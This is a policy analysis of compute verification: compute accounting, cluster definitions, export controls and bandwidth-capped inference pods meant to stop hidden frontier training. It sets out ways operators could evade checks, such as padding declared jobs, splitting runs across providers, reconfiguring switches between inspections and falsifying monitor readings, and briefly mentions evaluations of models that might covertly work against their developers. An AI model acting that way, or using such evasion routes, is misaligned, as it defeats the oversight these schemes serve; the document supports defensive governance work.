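Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets a verifier check the entries. The verifier doesn't have to identify every job, as long as the operator can show that too few of the total chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited training run.

An operator with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the verifier accepts the operator's account of 69 million, 3 million remain unexplained. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak does about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, some 4 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the revoked US executive order. A training run at the threshold would need about 70 million chip-hours, nearly the whole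 fleet for the whole month.

The result is less reassuring over a longer period or for a larger operator. All rows below assume 40 per cent of peak performance, and the fleet in the last row is about the size of Google's at the end of 2025.

| Fleet and period | Chip-hours available | Chip-hours unexplained | Operations they could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, one month | 72 million | 3 million (4.2%) | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
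| The same fleet, twelve such months | 864 million | 36 million (4.2%) | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The same twelve months, in eight-bit arithmetic | 864 million | 36 million (4.2%) | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 5 million H100-equivalents, one month | 3.6 billion | 72 million (2%) | 10<sup>26</sup> |

A rule that allows every operator the same percentage of unexplained time would therefore be far too generous to the largest ones. The allowance has to be an absolute number of chip-hours, counted over at least the length of a plausible training run. Google would then have to explain well over 98 per cent of its chip-hours. By comparison, Meta's scheduler, which its engineers present as highly efficient, leaves 2 per cent of GPU time unallocated in normal operation.

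The figures in the table are upper limits. Unallocated time often comes in short gaps scattered across many machines, and a standard training run can't use gaps of a few minutes on chips in different buildings. A verifier could reasonably worry less about 3 million scattered chip-hours than about 4,000 neighbouring chips missing from the register all month, although the totals are about the same.

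A more serious weakness is that an operator can hide work inside the hours it has explained. Choudhury and colleagues distinguish the allocation of a GPU to a job from its utilisation, because a chip may spend much of its allotted time waiting for data. An operator could declare 13 million chip-hours for a legitimate job that needed only 10 million and use the other 3 million for something else, and the register would still balance. Catching this requires evidence about the work itself, which a verifier could get through recomputation, by re-running a sample of the declared jobs. Scher and Thiergart include partial re-running in their scheme and acknowledge that proving too little time remains for other work is "non-trivial" under most methods of classifying work.

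### How far to trust the records

The operator writes its own scheduling records and can change them. This matters most when the operator is also the developer, as Google, Meta and SpaceX are. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for cloud providers that act as intermediaries between developers and the government and report on their customers. They insist that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use of its own chips internal. Their scheme can impose the same duties on such a company, but the company would be reporting on itself, which is less credible than an independent provider reporting on a customer.

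A provider that rents chips to a developer may not know what the developer is doing with them. If the developer rents 50,000 chips for a year and runs its own scheduler on them, the provider's records may contain a single entry for the whole year, while the developer holds the detailed job records. The provider can still measure the machines' power draw and the amount of data crossing its network, but its billing records will look much the same whether the developer trains a model or serves one.

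A developer could also spread one run over several providers. Seven companies could each supply 10 million of the 70 million chip-hours in a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each provider could truthfully report that the customer had used about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart worry about a more extreme version, in which many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run together. Twenty such sites would have the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. The danger depends largely on how well low-communication training works.

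The obvious remedy is for an authority to add up each customer's use across all providers. Every provider would then have to identify its customers properly, including those that rent through subsidiaries. Heim and colleagues note that the 2023 executive order moved towards identity checks only for foreign customers of American providers, and they propose extending the checks to domestic customers at the frontier. They also warn that developers could move their work to countries with weaker oversight. A national register would miss any part of a run that took place on chips abroad.

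### Cross-checks and auditors on site

Scheduling records are more convincing when they agree with other records that different people keep for different reasons. Purchasing records are the simplest example. In the planning process that Meta describes for its training hardware, company leaders approve a plan, staff order servers and racks, and the infrastructure teams bring them online and meter their use. The number of chips in the scheduler should match the number the company bought, minus those that are broken, in storage or awaiting installation. A large difference would suggest that some chips were running outside the scheduler.

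A verifier can use billing records to check an operator's claims about inference. On the February day described earlier, DeepSeek's service produced 168 billion output tokens in about 43,500 chip-hours, or nearly 4 million tokens per chip-hour. If the company had declared twice as many chip-hours for the same number of tokens, a verifier could have asked what the extra chips were doing. There might be an innocent explanation, since longer prompts, larger models and faster responses all raise the chip-hours needed per token. The check can therefore expose large false claims about inference, but probably not a diversion of 5 or 10 per cent.

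Power and network data could reveal other contradictions. Chips that the scheduler lists as idle shouldn't draw nearly full power for a week, and supposedly separate serving replicas shouldn't exchange terabytes with one another every few seconds. It is harder to establish whether such readings can reliably distinguish training from inference when the operator is trying to deceive.

These checks make lying harder but not impossible. To hide a large run, an operator would have to keep several sets of records consistent. That would probably involve staff in purchasing, finance and data-centre operations as well as the people training the model, and each additional person is a possible whistleblower. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and they note that both have strong precedents.

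One proposal is to put inspectors inside data centres, where they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately because it needs no new technology. An inspector can confirm that the chips exist and see how cables connect them, but will learn little about the software by looking at racks. Checking the scheduler requires access to the company's internal systems.

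### What embedded evaluators can see

Two developers promised access of roughly this kind in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and examine its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

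Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

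Anthropic has gone further in practice. It gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far.

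Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Excluding architecture would matter a good deal for compute accounting, because an evaluator who doesn't know how many weights the model uses for each token can't independently estimate how many chip-hours the run should have taken. The evaluator therefore can't easily tell whether the declared figure is inflated. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason. Clubic also reports that the company regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, so it would be unlikely to publish an account of its chip-hours even if METR could see one.

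OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what the four organisations may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers. Scheduling records and chip-hours are not on the list, although "technical documentation" could cover some of them.

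The agreements are also narrower than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to and can withhold information from the assessors on grounds such as security or intellectual property. METR had suggested in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged that the scope they agreed on was narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they don't provide employee-level access. He points out that they are short pilots without access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

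The evaluators' assignments have little to do with how the companies use their chips. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples of its checkpoints and rollouts. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. The recent work METR (2026) lists on its website consists of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and other studies of how models behave. These are sensible priorities for people worried about what the models might do, but nobody in these programmes appears to be responsible for reconciling a company's chip-hours with its declared training runs.

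Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, and the published terms cover the developers' own systems and staff. To confirm that a developer had declared all its capacity, an evaluator with that job would also need rental records from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and every other supplier.

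## Defining a training cluster by size and interconnect

A rule that covers only training clusters has to define them. Existing definitions mostly rely on a group of chips' total computing power and the speed of the links between them. Outsiders can check these properties more easily than an operator's account of what its chips are doing. However, large, modern inference fleets often also have high computing power and fast links.

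### Two American thresholds and a draft treaty

The best-known definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report very large training runs, as well as the location and total computing power of their largest clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules for these reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second (Mayer Brown, 2024) and left out the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

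*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a far stricter definition. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superhuman AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also require all "covered chip clusters" to be in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

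| Definition | Minimum size | Connection or location |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | One data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits a second |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | More than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Networking above 300 gigabits a second |
| Covered chip cluster (2025 draft treaty) | More than the computing power or memory of 16 H100s | Same site, or more than 25 gigabits a second between servers, or networked to work together |

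No government appears to have adopted a new definition of this kind in 2026. An American order of July 2025 on data-centre construction (Federal Register, 2025) defines a data-centre project to cover facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The definition lists inference and training together and doesn't mention networks. By Epoch AI's conversion, 100 megawatts supports about 98,000 H100-equivalents.

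### What 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second means

Reaching the Commerce proposal's threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 50,500 in eight-bit arithmetic. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations but did not specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s could be above or below the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, which gives an H100 almost the same score in both formats.

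Newer chips reach the threshold with much less equipment. A cluster using eight-bit arithmetic needs 20,000 GB300 chips, or about 278 racks, which draw up to 39 megawatts.

The cluster threshold was also high compared with the order's reporting threshold for training runs, which covered any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A hall of 100 GB300 racks could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 80 days, as calculated earlier, but it has only 36 per cent of the computing power needed to count as a reportable cluster.

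A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In September 2024, when the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, the largest site in the world had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, about twice the threshold of 50,500 H100s in eight-bit arithmetic. By mid-2026, that threshold was less than 5 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. The Bureau planned to update its thresholds, and any similar rule would have to do the same or cover more and more inference fleets.

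The proposal covers machines that are "transitively connected", so two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast connections joins them. This network condition is also ambiguous, because the proposal doesn't specify whether 300 gigabits a second refers to one link or to all of a machine's links combined. A server with four links of 200 gigabits a second each would fall below the threshold if it applies to each link, but well above it if it applies to the total.

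### A threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many chips would take too long to exceed their main limit. In eight-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of peak speed, they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The threshold would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The network limit of 25 gigabits a second is higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centres.

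This definition covers practically all serious inference. Five GB300 chips have more memory than 16 H100s, and one copy of a trillion-weight model needs at least eight GB300s. A company that served the model to even one customer would therefore have a covered cluster.

The treaty's drafters intended this. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored facilities, and inspectors would determine whether the chips there were training or serving. The definition only identifies which hardware to monitor. Targeted coverage would use the definition itself to decide which hardware is exempt from monitoring, so mistakes in the definition would matter much more.

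### Chips designed to fit export rules

American export controls show how defining use by hardware works in practice, although they apply to individual chips rather than clusters. In October 2022 they restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded a threshold for computing power and also had fast connections to other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), connections counted as fast if their total data rate, in both directions, was 600 gigabytes a second or more.

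NVIDIA responded to US export controls in March 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with chip-to-chip links slow enough to comply. It was on sale for nearly seven months, according to IFP, a think tank that argued in April 2025 for tighter controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and says this took less than two months.

The connection limit was quite loose. A chip just below it could send almost 2,400 gigabits a second in each direction, about three times what a GB300's scale-out connection carries. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that a moderate reduction in link speed doesn't prevent a capable developer from training a strong model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of much tighter limits. Training V3 also took only about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to Scher and colleagues, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for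 Grok 4.

The cluster definitions set very different thresholds. DeepSeek's cluster had about 2 per cent of the computing power in Executive Order 14110's threshold, so the order would not have covered a cluster like it. But the cluster was 128 times the size at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty.

In October 2023 the Bureau removed the interconnect criterion and added "performance density", which measures computing power relative to chip size. The new rule made the H800 subject to export controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the changes as a response to workarounds. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes the Bureau as saying that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

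NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, kept links of up to 900 gigabytes a second but had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power in 16-bit arithmetic. The reduced computing power matters much less for inference than for training, because generating tokens depends heavily on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory. IFP, citing SemiAnalysis, puts the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference.

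A definition based on computing power can therefore be badly wrong about an inference fleet. IFP reported that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. These chips have the 16-bit computing power of about 195,000 H100s, but if IFP's inference figure is right, they could do the inference work of 1.56 million H100s.

The H20 can also train models, but the 90-day example run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 2.2 million H20s instead of 325,000 H100s. Smaller runs are more practical. IFP argues that the Chinese company Tencent probably used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model, which took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, because Tencent's published code mentions the chip. IFP acknowledges that the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, so the claim about the full training run is plausible but unproven.

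A separate export rule restricts chips, including less powerful ones, if the buyer will use them in a Chinese "supercomputer". JD Supra quotes the definition, which covers a system that can do at least 200 million billion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP estimates that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed and take up roughly 15,300 cubic feet. The definition doesn't mention networks or training, so it covers inference halls as well as training clusters. An operator could also avoid it by spreading the same racks over about three times the space and using longer cables so that they still work together.

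### Inference that needs a fast network

A definition based on size and network speed works best if inference copies are small and independent. Many are, but some of the largest models need fast connections between servers even for inference.

The American definitions cover too much when they include clusters that only serve mixture-of-experts models. Much of such a model consists of separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many servers, as DeepSeek does, and the servers then send each token's data to the right experts and back at many stages of the calculation. A single copy of the model may use only a small part of the fleet, but a rule that includes everything transitively connected counts all copies on the same fast network as one cluster. A hall of 300 GB300 racks would exceed 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second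 even if it never trained a model.

Definitions based on size and interconnect also wrongly include inference fleets when operators split inference between two groups of machines. Reading a prompt requires a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed, so different machines may suit the two tasks. The machines that read the prompt must send their stored results to the machines that generate the answer. If a model stores 100 kilobytes for each token, a 10,000-token prompt produces one gigabyte. Sending that takes 0.08 seconds at 100 gigabits a second and 0.8 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, a delay that users could notice.

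Raising the network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second would exempt few modern inference fleets, because the GB300's standard 800-gigabit connection exceeds both figures.

### Training that the definition misses or misidentifies

The order applies only to clusters in a single data centre, so it covers too little when one training run uses several sites. Two data centres with 40,000 H100s each would both fall below the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in eight-bit arithmetic, although together they would exceed it. Meta already runs single jobs across several buildings in a region, so a rule would at least have to specify whether buildings on one campus count as one data centre.

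Leaving out the single-site condition, as the Commerce proposal did, solves only part of this problem. To meet the definition, the sites would still need links of more than 300 gigabits a second that count as "data center networking", and developers who use low-communication training could manage with slower ones. Scher and colleagues cover this case by including chips that are networked to work together, whatever the speed of their links. But applying that condition requires evidence of what the sites are working on, which a hardware-based definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

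A definition based on size and interconnect can also cover too much. It would count a cluster that trains only recommender systems if the cluster is large enough to pass the threshold, which is an error if the rule is about general-purpose frontier models. Smaller recommender clusters would not normally count, unless they shared a fast network with enough other chips to pass the threshold.

The draft treaty would allow exceptions to its training limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its technical body considers safe. Recommender systems might qualify. But the hardware that trains them can often train language models too, so someone would have to keep checking that the operator was using it only for the permitted purpose.

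A cluster is harder to classify when its operator has installed a fast network but isn't using it for training. The American definitions refer to a cluster's theoretical maximum capacity, so they still cover a training hall after its run ends and it begins serving users. That is too broad for a rule about current training, but appropriate for one about the ability to train.

### Installed connections and current settings

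Software can change how some networks are connected without anyone moving a cable. An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors or similar parts to direct light between whichever fibres the software selects. Google uses such switches in its TPU clusters. An operator with 60,000 H100s could set the switches to create two separate groups of 30,000. In eight-bit arithmetic, each group would be below the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, but the whole hall would exceed it as soon as software rejoined them.

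A definition based on current connections covers too little here, because the operator could separate the groups for an inspection and reconnect them afterwards. A definition based on every connection the switches could make would always cover the hall, but it would also cover inference fleets whose owners installed the same switches to route around broken machines.

Ordinary network switches raise the same problem, because their settings can block traffic between groups of racks. The installed topology is the physical layout of chips, cables and switches, while the configured topology is the set of connections that the current settings allow.

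Inspectors can check the installed topology, which changes slowly, by tracing cables, counting ports and comparing the equipment with purchase records. They can't see the configured topology by looking at the hardware, so they need access to the switches or trustworthy logs, and a reading may be out of date within a day.

The 2022 export rule covered chips that had fast connections and chips that were "programmable to have" them, so a manufacturer could not escape it with a software setting that the buyer might reverse. A cluster rule could similarly count every connection that the installed equipment can make. This would be much easier to enforce than a rule about current settings, but it would also cover more inference clusters.

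An operator can also change a cluster's topology after installation. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) records a comment on the 2022 export controls warning that a Chinese operator could present itself as below the supercomputer threshold and add equipment later. The commenter wrote that an installation "may be quietly upgraded by the operator", so exporters may not be able to rely on a customer's one-time statement about how it will use the hardware.

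Regular updates to the register help only if they are frequent enough. The draft treaty would require countries to register the chips and interconnects in each covered cluster and update the register at least every 90 days. It would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, but not before anyone changed network settings. A cluster with a peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that peak, could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, so an operator could reconnect a hall, finish the run and restore the old settings between two updates. Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuing access to the chips, but an exempt inference fleet under targeted coverage might have no such inspections.

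The easiest exemption to verify would therefore be one for halls whose racks have no fast network between them. These halls could still run a good deal of inference, since a GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model several times over. The operator would lose some flexibility, such as the ability to split prompt reading and answer generation between racks.

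The exemption would also have to limit the size of the scale-up domain, because a rule based only on the scale-out network could exempt one of Google's 9,600-chip superpods.

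## Limiting bandwidth so that inference hardware cannot train large models

A hall with no fast network between its racks is fairly easy to exempt because it is badly suited to large-scale training, however its owner labels it. Several researchers propose creating this condition deliberately. The operator would divide its inference chips into small groups, called pods, with ordinary fast links inside each pod and a strict limit on the bandwidth in and out. Each pod could still answer users' requests, but thousands of pods together would make a very slow training cluster. The verifier would check that the limit is in place and that nothing bypasses it, without having to infer what each chip is doing.

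### From fixed sets to pods

The idea goes back to a working paper that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published in January 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. They were looking for technical ways to exempt chips from US export controls, according to the full title given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One of their ideas was the "fixed set", which *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes as a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to chips outside the group. Kulp later co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which proposes encrypted links for a similar purpose.

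A manufacturer would have to build a fixed set into new hardware. Scher and Thiergart moved the limit into the network equipment, so that operators could apply it to chips they already own. A physical switch at the edge of each pod would have two settings, one allowing perhaps 400 gigabits a second and the other only 1 megabit a second. Cameras and random inspections would show which setting was in use, without inspectors needing to see the operator's code, data or model weights. Scher and Thiergart expected development to take less than two years, since most of the equipment already exists.

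An operator could return its pods to full speed if the rules changed. A country that abandoned an agreement could do so just as easily. Scher and Thiergart think limits meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent.

A pod should be large enough to run a model efficiently, but not much larger. Scher and Thiergart use 128 H100s as their example, because Meta used that many for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pretraining. About ten chips could hold the weights of some of the best models of 2024, but larger groups serve users more efficiently.

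### The gap in traffic

The proposal works only if copies of a model exchange far less data during inference than during training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradients total 1.34 terabytes. In a standard training step, each node (here, the group of chips that holds one copy of the model) sends that amount and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages about 270 gigabytes a second, which they round down to 100 gigabytes (10<sup>11</sup> bytes) a second.

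For inference, they assume that each GPU processes 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes two bytes. A node of 72 GPUs then exchanges about 1.4 megabytes a second with systems outside it. By these figures, training needs about 70,000 times as much traffic.

An ordinary scale-out network can easily handle the training traffic, since the connections of a 72-chip GB300 rack can carry 7.2 terabytes a second each way. A cap of 10 megabytes a second would leave more than enough bandwidth for text inference, but the gradient exchange, which should fit within a ten-second training step, would take 37 hours.

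Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that both estimates are rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten in the unfavourable direction, training would still need 700 times as much traffic as inference. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart found an even wider gap for Llama 3.1 405B. They calculated 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for gradients and 85 kilobytes a second for tokens, a ratio of 1.5 million. Their ratio is higher mainly because they assumed much slower inference, at about 300 tokens a second per chip. Faster inference moves more tokens, so an operator that improves its chips or software may need a higher cap.

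The gap also exists only between complete copies of a model. Within a copy, the chips exchange data constantly in both training and inference. A pod therefore has to hold at least one whole copy, and an operator that spreads a model's experts over many servers would have to keep them all inside the pod. If one group of machines reads prompts and another generates the answers, both groups would also have to be in the same pod, because sending the stored results for the 10,000-token prompt in the earlier example would take nearly 17 minutes at one megabyte a second.

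### Low-communication training

Researchers have worked for several years on training methods that exchange much less data, usually for practical reasons. Prime Intellect, for example, wants to train models on chips spread across continents. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023.

Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately on its own text for, say, 100 steps. Each group then calculates how its weights have changed. The groups average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and begin another round. They exchange data once instead of 100 times, so traffic falls about a hundredfold. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

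The published evidence comes mostly from small models. Scher and Thiergart report that DiLoCo performed about as well as standard training at 150 million weights, with exchanges every 500 steps. At 1.1 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that DiLoCo did slightly worse than standard training when exchanges happened every 125 steps, and worse still when they happened every 500. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from August 2026, puts the largest public runs of this kind at about 10 billion weights. But it relies on a 2024 technical report about the INTELLECT-1 model, so developers may well have trained larger models this way since.

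Developers can also compress the updates. One method shrank gradients 117-fold without harming the results, although only in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart combine a hundredfold saving from each technique into a 10,000-fold reduction, which they think is likely possible. For Llama 3.1 405B, this cuts the traffic from 131 gigabytes a second to 13.1 megabytes a second, about the speed of a good home internet connection. The ratio of training traffic to inference traffic falls from 1.5 million to about 150.

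Scher and Thiergart's estimate weakens the premise that frontier training needs a tightly connected cluster. If it is right, chips still need fast links within each group, because every group trains a whole copy of the model, but the groups could be in different buildings or even different countries. Results at 10 billion weights are weak evidence about a model with a trillion, and multiplying savings from two separate experiments is optimistic. Even so, it would be risky to exempt a hall just because its racks have no data-centre network between them, since an ordinary one-gigabit Ethernet cable carries nearly ten times the estimated traffic.

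They set their example limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second with this in mind. At that rate, even the low-communication run would take about 100 times as long as it should, while text inference would use about two-thirds of the limit.

Another method, pipeline parallelism, splits the model's layers between groups of chips and passes each token's intermediate results from one group to the next. These results are much smaller than a full set of gradients but much larger than the tokens themselves. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each token needs 10,000 bytes at every crossing between pods, so the limit lets through 12.5 tokens a second. Meta's Llama training run processed 2.6 million tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, the restricted run would be about 2,000 times slower.

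### A prototype on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested interconnect limits on real hardware, in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100s, connected by a 100-gigabit link. Software on each server counted the data that passed over the link.

The training tests fine-tuned two models across both servers, Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. They also trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. The inference tests generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

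| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2–3 gigabytes a second, continuously |
| DiLoCo training | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes a second on average |

Video caused less traffic than images because each clip takes so long to compute. Every kind of inference stayed below one megabyte a second once the model had loaded, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose that rate as the limit for their setup. The result partly addresses Scher and Thiergart's worry that limits might force operators to stop generating images and video. But the image peaks were more than five times the 125 kilobytes a second that Scher and Thiergart had suggested.

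The one-megabyte limit would be too low for a full rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 modern GPUs need 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone. If the GPUs generated images at the same rate per chip as the test servers, traffic would peak at about 25 megabytes a second. Their protocol lets an operator negotiate a higher limit if it can show that its inference needs one, but every increase also makes training faster.

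DiLoCo cut the total data exchanged from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic. The test is therefore better evidence that basic DiLoCo can be detected than that a bandwidth cap would block it. At 2 gigabytes a second, sending the standard run's 10 terabytes would take about an hour and a half. Under a hard cap of one megabyte a second, sending DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours, a roughly twentyfold slowdown. Scher and Thiergart wanted a hundredfold slowdown. The test also left out more advanced versions of DiLoCo, which need less communication.

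Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit. At one megabyte a second, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take nearly eight days to load. Scher and Thiergart calculate that Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days under their stricter limit. They suggest allowing full speed briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either permitting infrequent bursts or sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, where they would be checked first. The trusted server seems safer, because low-communication training also sends its data in infrequent bursts.

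Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the prototype's weaknesses. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own computers, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not watch every possible connection. The models were small enough for one or two GPUs, and the tests left out techniques common in large services, such as reusing the stored results of earlier prompts. They consider the work a starting point and want others to repeat it on better hardware and try harder to defeat the monitor.

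Despite these weaknesses, a software monitor could be useful between parties that mostly trust each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install one in a couple of person-weeks. The monitor counts bytes without reading them, whereas the network taps that other researchers propose usually record the content. Operators could encrypt the traffic without affecting the count.

Separate hardware would be harder to tamper with than software on the operator's servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual compute trays. The prototype uses data processing units, which are programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic. They call the work successful but give no measurements.

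### Rack-sized pods and random routing

Lucid Computing proposes a more elaborate system aimed at very large new models. Lucid develops verification systems, so it has an interest in the design looking feasible. When the brief appeared, Lucid had built none of the system and nobody had tried to defeat the design, but Lucid planned a proof of concept at a partner's cluster.

Each of Lucid's pods is one rack with 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips and 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. This is enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A network device limits the pod to 1 gigabit, or 125 megabytes, a second in each direction, averaged over a minute.

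Lucid chose the cap by estimating the traffic of a very busy inference pod. A pod reading prompts at full speed might take in 450,000 tokens a second, which is 5 to 6 megabytes of text including overhead, or 30 to 60 megabytes if the prompts contain many images. The cap is at least twice the highest of these figures. It is still far below the normal speed of a single link between racks, which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives as 100 to 800 gigabits a second.

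The proposals differ enormously in how much traffic they allow per chip:

| Proposal | Pod | Cap in each direction | Cap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kilobytes a second | 1 kilobyte a second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 megabyte a second | 500 kilobytes a second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 megabytes a second | 1.7 megabytes a second |
| No cap | 72 GB300s | 7.2 terabytes a second | 100 gigabytes a second |

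Lucid's cap is so much looser partly because the company would also prevent pods from contacting one another directly. All requests would pass through a router that sends each one to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Any pod could answer a user, because every pod would run the same model. In pipeline parallelism, however, each pod holds a particular part of the model and needs data from the pod holding the previous part. Most messages would reach the wrong pod and waste some of its limited bandwidth.

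The design is meant to prevent anyone from training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times larger than the current frontier. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips have to store gradients and other values as well as the weights. Lucid estimates that this model would need at least 480 terabytes, far more than one pod has. DiLoCo would not avoid the problem, because each of its groups has to hold a whole copy of the model, and each copy would have to span many pods with constant traffic between them.

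Lucid calculates the slowdown as T × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × c). The values below are for an operator that also uses the slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs, which brings total memory to 30.5 terabytes per pod.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tokens a second that each pod could train on without the cap | 12,000 |
| S | Number of pods needed for one copy of the model | 16 |
| b | Bytes per token at each crossing between pods | 32,768 |
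| f | Share of pods for which a given message is useful | 1/16 |
| c | Cap, in bytes a second | 125 million |

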